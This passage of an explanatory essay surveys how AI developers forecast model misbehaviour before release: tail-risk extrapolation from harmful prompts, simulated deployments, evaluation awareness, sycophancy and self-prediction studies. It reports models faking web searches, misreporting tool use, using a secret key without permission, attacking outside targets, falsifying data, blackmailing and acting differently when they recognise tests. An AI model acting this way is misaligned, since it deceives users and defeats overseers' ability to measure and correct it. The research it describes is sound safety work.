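The line means that every tenfold increase in n multiplies log Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose Q(100) is 10⁻⁴ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻³. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. It should shrink by another quarter, to 2.25, when n is 10,000, and again to about 1.69 when n is 100,000, which makes Q(100,000) about 0.02. The worst of 100,000 prompts would therefore cause a failure about once in 50 attempts, compared with about once in 1,000 for the worst test prompt.

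To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these experiments, p was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling any replies.

When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts of the highest p were that close. A factor of ten is a loose standard, and some forecasts missed by far more, so the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk in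 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the method based on the highest scores. Underestimates matter most for safety because they can lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

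Small risks also add up over many prompts, as they do over repeated jailbreak attempts. Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one failure could be high even when no single prompt was likely to cause one.

The method assumes that prompts in the test and after release come from the same mix, so it does not cover attackers who adapt or customers who use a chatbot for a new purpose. The experiments checked forecasts only for deployments up to about 1,000 times as large as the tests, because checking them for billions of prompts would have cost too much.

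### Measuring a small probability cheaply

A harmful reply can take many forms, so measuring the total probability of all of them normally means sampling thousands of replies to each prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, did this for five small open models and 313 harmful requests, without using any jailbreaks. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

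The researchers then found a cheaper method, based on a standard statistical technique called importance sampling. They make a version of the model that misbehaves more often. To do this, they calculate the average difference between the model's activations on unsafe and safe examples, and add that difference to the activations while the model writes. They sample replies from this unsafe version and correct for its bias:

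estimate of p = (1/k) Σ h(y) × P_real(y) / P_unsafe(y)

Here k is the number of replies, and h(y) is 1 if reply y is harmful and 0 if it isn't. P_real(y) and P_unsafe(y) are the probabilities that the real model and the unsafe version write that reply. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful replies 10% of the time, and each one is 1,000 times less likely to come from the real model. About 50 of 500 replies from the unsafe version will be harmful, and each counts as 0.001. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000, a rate so low that 500 replies from the real model would probably have contained no harmful ones.

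This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It also showed that one harmless-looking paraphrase of a hateful request raised Phi-4's probability of a harmful reply from just under one in a million to 19%. An estimate for a single prompt is therefore a poor guide to the risk across all the ways people might word the same request.

Angell and colleagues also used 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases to forecast the worst results among the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. However, they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every request in one group also had paraphrases in the other. Forecasting the risk from new requests would be harder. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason before answering.

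### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Both methods need test prompts that resemble what users will send. OpenAI has such prompts in its records of ChatGPT conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used these records to forecast how OpenAI's new models would misbehave.

The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, after software has removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and the new model writes the next reply. A separate model, the grader, checks these replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies with each kind is the forecast of its rate after release. An automated audit also looks for kinds that nobody has listed yet. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations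 with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

Most safety tests instead use prompts written or selected to cause trouble. Such prompts can reveal how a model fails under pressure, but not how often it will fail in ordinary use. Replayed conversations also include situations that no test designer would have thought of.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others involved deception, such as inventing the results of a web search. The sample left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not hold for those.

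### How accurate were the forecasts?

The results for GPT-5.4 varied widely between kinds of misbehaviour. These are some of the best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
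| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A developer deciding whether to release a model may mainly want to know whether each problem will get better or worse. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with OpenAI's existing test, which uses real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved and covers only nine kinds of harmful content. Over three releases, the real rate of one of these kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%) and the existing test in 7 (54%). Three of the existing test's six misses concerned extremist content, where it had found no failures in either the old or the new model.

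The 13 cases make the simulation look somewhat better than it is, because a developer cannot know before release which rates will change a lot. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the existing test in 16.

The forecast rates were also close to the real ones in most cases. The correlation between them, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.91 over 60 pairs. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the method, reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, the forecast for a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would be either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

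Assuming that nothing will change would also produce a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are more than 100 times as common as others and tend to stay that way from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with this assumption for GPT-5.4. The simulation was better for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Its average penalty for bad forecasts was slightly higher, and a statistical test did not support the claim that it was better overall (p = 0.66).

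The penalty gives most weight to common misbehaviours, so a few of them largely determined this result. The simulation gained most from its forecast of lying about tools, but lost about as much on its forecast of fabricated facts. Calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining loss. For 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change. It therefore seems most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

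### The case of calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is a kind of deception that appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. A forum comment by Jayjader quotes OpenAI's explanation that a training bug had rewarded superficial use of the web tool.

This was the only significant new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knew of in the ChatGPT conversations from these releases. When the researchers later simulated the release of GPT-5.1 using conversations with GPT-5, their automated audit found it. OpenAI could therefore have discovered the problem before release, even though GPT-5 had not behaved this way in the original conversations. But the audit found only one behaviour, and a fairly common one, so this is weak evidence of how reliably it would find others.

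The same behaviour then produced the largest error for GPT-5.4. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If they had assumed no change from GPT-5.2's rate, they would have forecast 11.0.

To find out where such errors come from, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on conversations that people had held with it. Since the model and the conversations now matched real use, any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulated environment. They also compared these results with GPT-5.4's replies in the older conversations to measure the effect of the change in conversations. The two errors can offset each other. If the environment halves a rate and the change in conversations doubles it, the forecast will be accurate by luck.

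Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the test environment. Without that source of error, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that their tests used different software from ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can make a test environment more realistic, but they cannot know in advance what users will ask.

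The conversations also changed over time. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next. Part of this variation may have come from changes OpenAI made to the model's instructions. The researchers concluded that forecasts might improve if they were based only on the most recent conversations.

Even a perfect simulation would miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. For unknown kinds of misbehaviour, the researchers calculated a detection threshold of about 3 in 100,000. A behaviour that common would appear about 20 times on average in a sample of 700,000 replies, and very probably at least ten times. The calculation assumes that the audit always detects a behaviour that appears ten times.

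Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's records, so Williams and colleagues also tried forecasting from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with OpenAI's records to 2.44 with WildChat. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Simulating the tools that agents use

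An agent that edits files or sends messages is harder to simulate, because its later actions depend on what its earlier ones did. Testers could let a new model act on real systems, but it might delete data or leak secrets. They could also try to rebuild every file, website and account as it was during the original task, but this is usually impossible.

Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools. When the new model ran a command, the simulator wrote the response that the real computer might have given. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to its coding agent, Codex. At first, a language model asked to judge between one real and one simulated continuation of the same task mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time.

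The researchers then gave the simulator more resources, including the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The original record is least useful when the new model takes a very different approach from the old one. This is a serious limitation because testers often want to find unexpected approaches.

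By September 2026, OpenAI was using the method to assess a new release, GPT-6 Astra. It ran Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same 54,218 internal coding tasks (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). A monitoring program flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages without asking. OpenAI treats the comparison as evidence about use by its own employees and warns that outside customers may use the model differently.

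The bank could replay last month's conversations in its test copy of the payment system, but the chatbot could not move money when customers wrote those messages. Once customers know that it can, some will ask for different things, and the replayed conversations will contain none of those requests.

### When a model recognises a test

A test can also mislead because the model detects that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result. Contexts with no sign of a test are rare in testing but common in use.

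Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 99% of test cases, only about 10 cases in a test of 1,000 show how it behaves in real use. There is a 60% chance that it will behave well in all ten. The testers would then report no failures in 1,000 cases, although the model would misbehave in about one of every 20 real uses.

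Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are by asking separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of the model's work came from tests or real use. The copies labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. They relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations they mistook for tests involved schoolwork or users trying out the model's abilities. According to OpenAI, the copies labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones.

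A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also examined the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before its replies. In two groups of tests designed to reveal misalignment, 1.2% and 26.8% of cases included reasoning that explicitly raised the possibility of a test, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

There is evidence that recognising a test changes what models do. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that such recognition had already influenced the results of alignment tests. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests fell to 0%. Researchers then altered the model's activations to weaken its recognition of tests, and the rate rose to roughly 8%.

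Newer models make the problem harder. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure for the original tasks was 0.76%, although several different models carried those out. Astra's lower rate of serious misbehaviour does not seem to depend on this awareness. When OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

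Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found signs that Astra knew it was being tested in 41% of its runs at a high reasoning setting. In one test, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because the model often recognised that it was being tested.

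Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment that appeared to have been given internet access by mistake. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. In its reasoning, it often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that the targets were fake, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. The institute had not yet determined whether this was the case, and it noted that models from other companies had carried out real attacks after wrongly concluding that parts of their environment were simulated.

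### A failure that nobody was measuring

Even common failures can go undetected in every test before release. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning its responses were aimed too much at pleasing users. Besides flattering them, it confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI recognised the problem by 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

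OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good before the release. The small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the experts' impressions and released the new version.

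The failure was common and users had already met it in the A/B test, so a larger sample would not have helped. The test measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery. The results therefore improved partly because of the fault the testers needed to find.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One rewarded the model in training for replies that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. As in the two-unit network, the effect of one change depended on the others, so testing each change alone could not show what they would do together.

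OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy, and said it would block releases over behavioural problems even when the evidence came from testers' impressions. Replaying old conversations might have exposed the problem, but only if the grader or the audit had counted flattery as misbehaviour. Related problems are still hard to measure. One of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the later study was encouraging unhealthy emotional dependence on the chatbot. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 32.1.

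### What a test can establish

A model that completes a task in a test can do that task, so tests establish a minimum level of ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that they do not establish a maximum, because someone else may get better results from the same model. In one test of hacking skills, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of a certain type. Other researchers then gave it better tools and a better procedure, and it exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

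Barnett and Thiergart think testers could still judge the risk of misuse if they were better than any attacker at drawing out a model's abilities. Testers may have advantages, such as access to a version of the model without safety training, but these disappear if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic about models that might cause harm on their own initiative. A tester can place a model in a situation where it could misbehave, apparently without being caught. Misbehaviour would reveal a problem, but good behaviour would not rule one out, because the model may have recognised the test or may behave differently in a situation the tester did not think of. They conclude that developers should not rely on tests as their main way of keeping AI safe.

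Their argument is about what a model can do, or might do in new situations. It applies less to how often a model misbehaves in familiar conversations, because a large random sample can put an upper limit on that rate. If a grader that reliably detects a failure finds none in 700,000 replies randomly sampled from such conversations, the rate is very probably below about 1 in 230,000. This limit is useful for judging everyday deception, but it gives little reassurance about a failure that would be catastrophic even once.

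### Scoring developers on their predictions

A developer's forecasts also provide evidence of how well it understands its model. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, published by the research organisation GovAI in April 2024, Chan suggested that regulators could use this evidence in a system where developers would need approval before releasing certain high-risk models.

The developer would submit a model and the results of its own tests. The regulator would prepare new tests with the same kind of task but a wider range of inputs. It would describe these tests to the developer in detail, without letting the developer run them, and ask whether the model would succeed at each one. The regulator would then run the tests and compare the results with the developer's predictions. If the predictions were little better than chance, the regulator could ask for more testing, require closer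 monitoring after release, or block the release until the predictions improved.

The new tests for the bank's chatbot might include a customer who asks for a refund in two languages, or an error message from the payment system that contains an instruction. A developer who understood why the chatbot passed the earlier tests should be able to predict which of these it would fail.

Scoring the answers fairly would be difficult. If the model passes 95% of the new tests, a developer who always answers "yes" will be right 95% of the time, even without understanding the model. Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group who know only basic facts, such as the model's size. OpenAI's correlation of 0.91 shows why such a comparison matters, because assuming no change did about as well for GPT-5.4. A regulator might also want to penalise developers more for underestimating a danger than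 for overestimating it. Developers could then protect themselves by always predicting the worst, so Chan proposes that regulators also assess the reasoning behind each prediction.

Chan acknowledges that scoring developers on their predictions might not be worth the effort. A regulator could simply run the additional tests and judge the model by the results, even if the developer had not expected them. Scoring each developer would also be of little use if none can predict its models well. Good predictions on a second set of tests would be only indirect evidence about real use, especially if the model recognised both sets as tests.

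Regulators would also have to decide when a prediction becomes final. OpenAI publicly registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. It replaced them on 20 April, after improving the simulation but before anyone on the research team had looked at the real rates. The researchers later corrected errors in the figures for the comparison methods. When they checked whether the simulation predicted the real rates more accurately than the existing test with adversarial prompts, the p-value was 0.13 with the March forecasts, 0.006 with the April ones and 0.047 after the corrections. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the March forecasts, which OpenAI made before release, would not have shown a statistically significant improvement.

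## Can behaviour in a new kind of situation be predicted from behaviour elsewhere?

OpenAI could forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave in ChatGPT because it had real ChatGPT conversations to replay. The bank has no record of a chatbot moving its customers' money, so it has to rely on evidence from elsewhere, such as how well the chatbot does related tasks, how other models behave, and what the chatbot says it would do.

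Some of these forecasts concern a model's abilities (what it can do), and others its dispositions (what it tends to do). For example, a model may be able to write a convincing lie but rarely do so. So far, researchers have predicted abilities more successfully than dispositions.

### The same problems in another language

Suppose the bank has tested its chatbot in English and French and now wants to predict how it will behave in Estonian. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple version of this problem using school maths. The researchers prepared 100 problem templates in each of 15 languages and generated 20 problems from each template by changing the names and numbers. The maths is the same in every language, so differences in a model's scores between languages come mainly from the language itself.

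If p is the probability that a model solves a problem, a simplified version of their formula is

log[p / (1 − p)] = F + M + L + T + C

F combines features that anyone can look up, such as the model's size, the number of web pages in the language and how much the language's grammar differs from English grammar. M, L and T are adjustments for each model, language and template. C is an adjustment for each combination of model and language, much like the combination of wording and question in the "Please" experiment.

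To test the formula on a new language, the researchers fitted it to 14 of the 15 languages and forecast the scores in the one left out. The error was 3.2 percentage points for a language's average score across models, and 6.0 points for a single model's score in that language. Always forecasting the average would have given errors of roughly 9 and 10 points, respectively.

The features of the languages explained 92% of the differences in score between languages, but only 23% of the differences particular to one model in one language. The largest prediction errors came from this second kind of difference. For example, Apertus-70B, an open model, solved 23% of the English problems, although the prediction from its size and the features of English was 75%. The scoring program counted a reply as wrong if it could not find an answer in the required format, so some of these gaps may be due to formatting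 rather than arithmetic.

With results from just ten templates in the new language, the errors fell to 2.4 and 4.2 points. The bank could therefore learn a good deal by testing the model on a few typical questions translated into Estonian, although the study covered only school maths and open models.

### Predicting success on a single question

An average score does not tell the bank which questions its chatbot will get wrong. Exam designers have a method for this, called item response theory. In its simplest form, each model has an ability a and each question has a difficulty b, and

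P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. Exam designers normally estimate a question's difficulty from earlier candidates' answers, but a new question has none yet.

Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, therefore used a question's text to estimate what the question requires. They also described each model by several abilities instead of one. They used 11 types of task, trained their program on 80% of the questions from one type, and tested it on the remaining 20% and on questions from the other types. They measured the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing.

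The program did well on new questions of a familiar type. On other types of task, it could sometimes still predict which of several models would answer a given question correctly. It was much closer to guessing when predicting which questions a given model would get wrong, which is what the bank needs to know. These results somewhat overstate the program's typical performance, because Shang and colleagues reported the 90th percentile of their scores rather than the average.

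One possible reason for the poor transfer is that the program learned a separate set of abilities for each type of task. *General Scales* tries to avoid this by using the same scales for every task. The method, which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) also uses, starts with written rubrics for rating how much of each kind of knowledge and reasoning a question demands. A question about early repayment of a loan might rate 3 for numerical reasoning and 2 for legal knowledge. These ratings form the question's demand profile.

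Researchers then run a model on many rated questions and train a second program, called an assessor, to predict from a demand profile whether the model will succeed. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports that such assessors predict well on both familiar and new tasks and benchmarks. If the chatbot usually succeeds on questions rated up to 4 on both scales, the bank has reason to expect a correct answer about the loan even if no test covered loans.

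A demand profile describes what a competent solver would need, so it leaves out details that should not affect performance but do. For example, the prompts with "Please" and "I order you" would have nearly the same profile, although GPT-4o did much better with one or the other on some questions.

### How people generalise about models

Customers and bank staff make informal predictions like this whenever they decide what to ask a chatbot. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 such predictions across 79 tasks. Participants saw a question that a person or a language model had answered correctly or incorrectly, and predicted whether the same person or model would get a related question right.

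MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) reports that participants predicted other people quite well but were much worse at predicting language models. Someone who can invert a matrix can almost certainly do simple arithmetic, and participants expected the same of a model, but models' strengths do not go together the way people's do.

These mistakes can make a better model more dangerous to rely on. When wrong answers had serious consequences, GPT-4 could do worse than smaller models on the questions people chose to give it, because its good answers made people too confident that it would get related questions right. GPT-4 is now old, and the researchers expected that people might make fewer of these mistakes with practice.

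### Asking a model what it would do

Dispositions are harder to test than abilities, because the situations that matter most may be expensive to build or too dangerous to try. An easier alternative is to describe the situation to the model and ask what it would do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether the answers predict what the model does.

They used nine evaluations of behaviour. In one, a user insists that the model's correct answer is wrong, and the researchers count how often the model gives in. In another, the model works as an airline's customer service agent, and customers press it to make changes that the airline's rules forbid. Others cover discrimination, lying under pressure, misuse of tools and blackmail, and one measures only knowledge.

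Each evaluation has several conditions, such as different academic subjects for the question on which the user pushes back. The researchers measured how often each model showed the behaviour in each condition, then compared 15 ways of predicting those rates. They tested six small or medium-sized models once each and three leading models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) both with and without reasoning, for 12 entries in all. The main measure was the correlation between predicted and real rates across conditions, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated.

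| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, given its own record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Another model's answer, given the same record | 0.28 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test items | 0.24 |
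| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the exact test items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test items | 0.35 |
| Its behaviour in newly invented scenarios of the same kind | 0.14 |
| The average behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. The predictions a model made from the exact items matched other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have learned roughly how AI assistants behave in general, probably from their training data, but little about their own particular habits.

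Models gave more flattering answers when the question was about themselves. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description estimated their own rate to be 15 percentage points lower than the rate for AI agents in general. A bank that wants a forecast would therefore do better to ask a model what a typical AI agent would do.

The leading models' answers about themselves were not detectably more accurate than the small models', though the data could not rule out a modest advantage. The researchers also trained four models, each on records of its own behaviour. The models learned to predict the recorded behaviour, but the training changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training.

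### When other models are a good guide

The poor result for invented scenarios is a problem for testers, because they usually prepare for situations they cannot reproduce by inventing similar ones. Basing the new scenarios on the exact test items did not help, as the correlation was 0.11. The method worked much better for blackmail and similar behaviour, with a correlation of 0.56. A low correlation means only that the scenarios did not show where a behaviour would be more or less common. Testers could still learn from them that a model sometimes behaves that way.

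The average behaviour of other models was the best predictor overall, but its accuracy varied widely from one behaviour to another. The correlation was 0.83 for knowledge and 0.89 for reward hacking (here, choosing an answer that earned more points but that the model believed was wrong), but −0.09 for breaking the airline's rules.

Blandfort and Pawar use these correlations to estimate how much of the variation is particular to one model:

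model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation with other models' average behaviour, and c is the highest correlation a perfect forecaster could achieve given measurement noise. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is about 0.56. It was about 0.04 for knowledge, since the same subjects were hard for all the models, and about 0.97 in the airline tests. The bank's chatbot will have a job much like the airline agent's, so other models' records may be of little use for predicting which requests will lead it to break the rules. The airline estimate is rough, though, because it is based on only seven test conditions.

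The study left out cases where a model never misbehaved in any condition, because there was no variation to predict. GPT-5.5, for instance, did not blackmail anyone or do anything similar in any of the 24 conditions of that evaluation. If it had predicted a rate of zero for itself, it would have been right. The researchers could not tell whether such models are really safer or had recognised that they were being tested.

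### Personality questionnaires

Some researchers hoped that personality tests would reveal stable dispositions in models as they do to some extent in people. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models a standard questionnaire on the "Big Five" traits, such as agreeableness and openness, and another on self-control. They then tested the models on tasks that measured risk-taking, bias, honesty and sycophancy.

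Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Instructing a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but had almost no effect on how often it gave in to a user's opinion.

Much of the same team later questioned whether this had been a fair test. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that even in people, broad traits only weakly predict particular actions, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.2. A trait is meant to describe a person across many situations, so it leaves out most of what matters in any one of them. Answers to questions about a specific intention predict people's actions better, with a correlation of about 0.47. The researchers therefore asked 11 models about the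 exact task ahead, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a gambling game.

When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation between what the models said and what they did was 0.40 across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. The Big Five questionnaire still predicted almost nothing. When the task came in a new conversation, only two of the 11 models still showed a clear positive link between the two.

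The correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty, which the researchers measured by how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy, but from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy. The models had described themselves fairly consistently in both conversations, but their sycophantic behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other. Their earlier answers seem to have influenced their behaviour by being part of the prompt. If the bank asks its chatbot whether it intends to follow the refund policy, a "yes" that stays in the context may make the chatbot more likely to follow it, but is poor evidence of what the chatbot will do in its next conversation.

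In both settings, the more strongly a model said it intended to avoid stereotypes, the more stereotyped its word associations tended to be. A developer who had measured this pattern could use it to forecast a model's behaviour, but would be misled by taking the model's answers at face value.

Some models may still contain something like a trait. *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) links patterns in one small model's activations to each of the Big Five traits. Strengthening or weakening a pattern shifted the model's advice in the expected direction across a separate set of situations. This shows that researchers can shift the model's behaviour in many situations at once, but not that the model behaves consistently when nobody intervenes.

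### From answers to actions

Many safety tests resemble questionnaires. They describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do, often with a list of options. In one example, the model is a babysitter and must choose between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something potentially lethal. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that good answers to such questions are weak evidence of what an agent built on the same model will do.

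An agent's input is much messier than a test question. A test might tell a model outright that the company will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent might find the same fact in one email among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy. Nobody would point out that the email raised a moral question or give the agent two options. The agent would have to build its own plan from many small steps, and the result of each step would change the context for the next. The software around the model may also supply memory or prompt it to make plans, which changes how it reaches a decision.

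The paper cites studies in which models refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried out the same requests when they worked as agents. It calls this evidence preliminary and accepts that nobody yet knows how large the difference usually is. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that a fuller description would not solve the problem. In the evaluation that included blackmail, models, including ones that did misbehave, estimated their own rate of misconduct at or near zero even after receiving the complete instructions and emails.

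A questionnaire can still reveal a problem, for instance if the chatbot writes that it would refund fees to get a better rating.

### Forecasting from one reasoning trace

Another approach is to train a separate program to make the forecast. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, did this for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Their program, a Behavior Forecaster, reads the prompt, reasoning and answer from a single run. One version predicts how likely the model is to give the same answer when given the same prompt again. Another predicts how much less likely that answer would become without a given part of the prompt.

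The researchers made the training data by running the model ten times on each prompt and ten more times on each shortened prompt. The forecaster starts as a copy of the model it will predict, and training adjusts its weights. Preparing the forecaster takes a lot of computing, but afterwards each forecast needs only one pass through the text.

The forecasters beat GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which made predictions from the same traces. For Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, the forecaster's predicted repeat rates had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual rates, compared with 0.22 for GPT-5.4 and 0.27 for Claude. The forecaster could learn which patterns in the reasoning went with unstable answers, while the larger models had to take the reasoning at face value. The trace mattered less for the second task, which involved removing parts of the prompt. For OLMo-3-7B-Think, another small model,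 leaving out the reasoning lowered the correlation on this task only from 0.72 to 0.71.

The researchers also trained OLMo's forecaster on two kinds of problem and tested it on a third, before and after brief extra training on that third kind.

| New kind of problem | Removed text, before | Removed text, after | Same answer again, before | Same answer again, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking factual claims | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
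| Logic puzzles | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Maths word problems | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

Without extra training, the forecasts of repeated answers ranged from useless to weak. The forecasts about removed text transferred better. Levy and colleagues expect that a forecaster for unfamiliar tasks would need a much wider range of training problems. Even a good forecaster needs a trace from the situation it is forecasting, so the bank could use it to judge whether the chatbot's present answer is unstable, but not to predict what the chatbot will do with a request nobody has sent.

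### From one agent to a team

Companies increasingly have several agents work together, and tests of a single agent may not show how a team will behave. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gave the same tasks to one agent and to a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers, who all ran on the same model.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The researchers chose the numbers so that no program could do both, which forced the agents to choose between safety and cost. The test group of 100 patients included 28 with sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the first goal. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging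 everyone else at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

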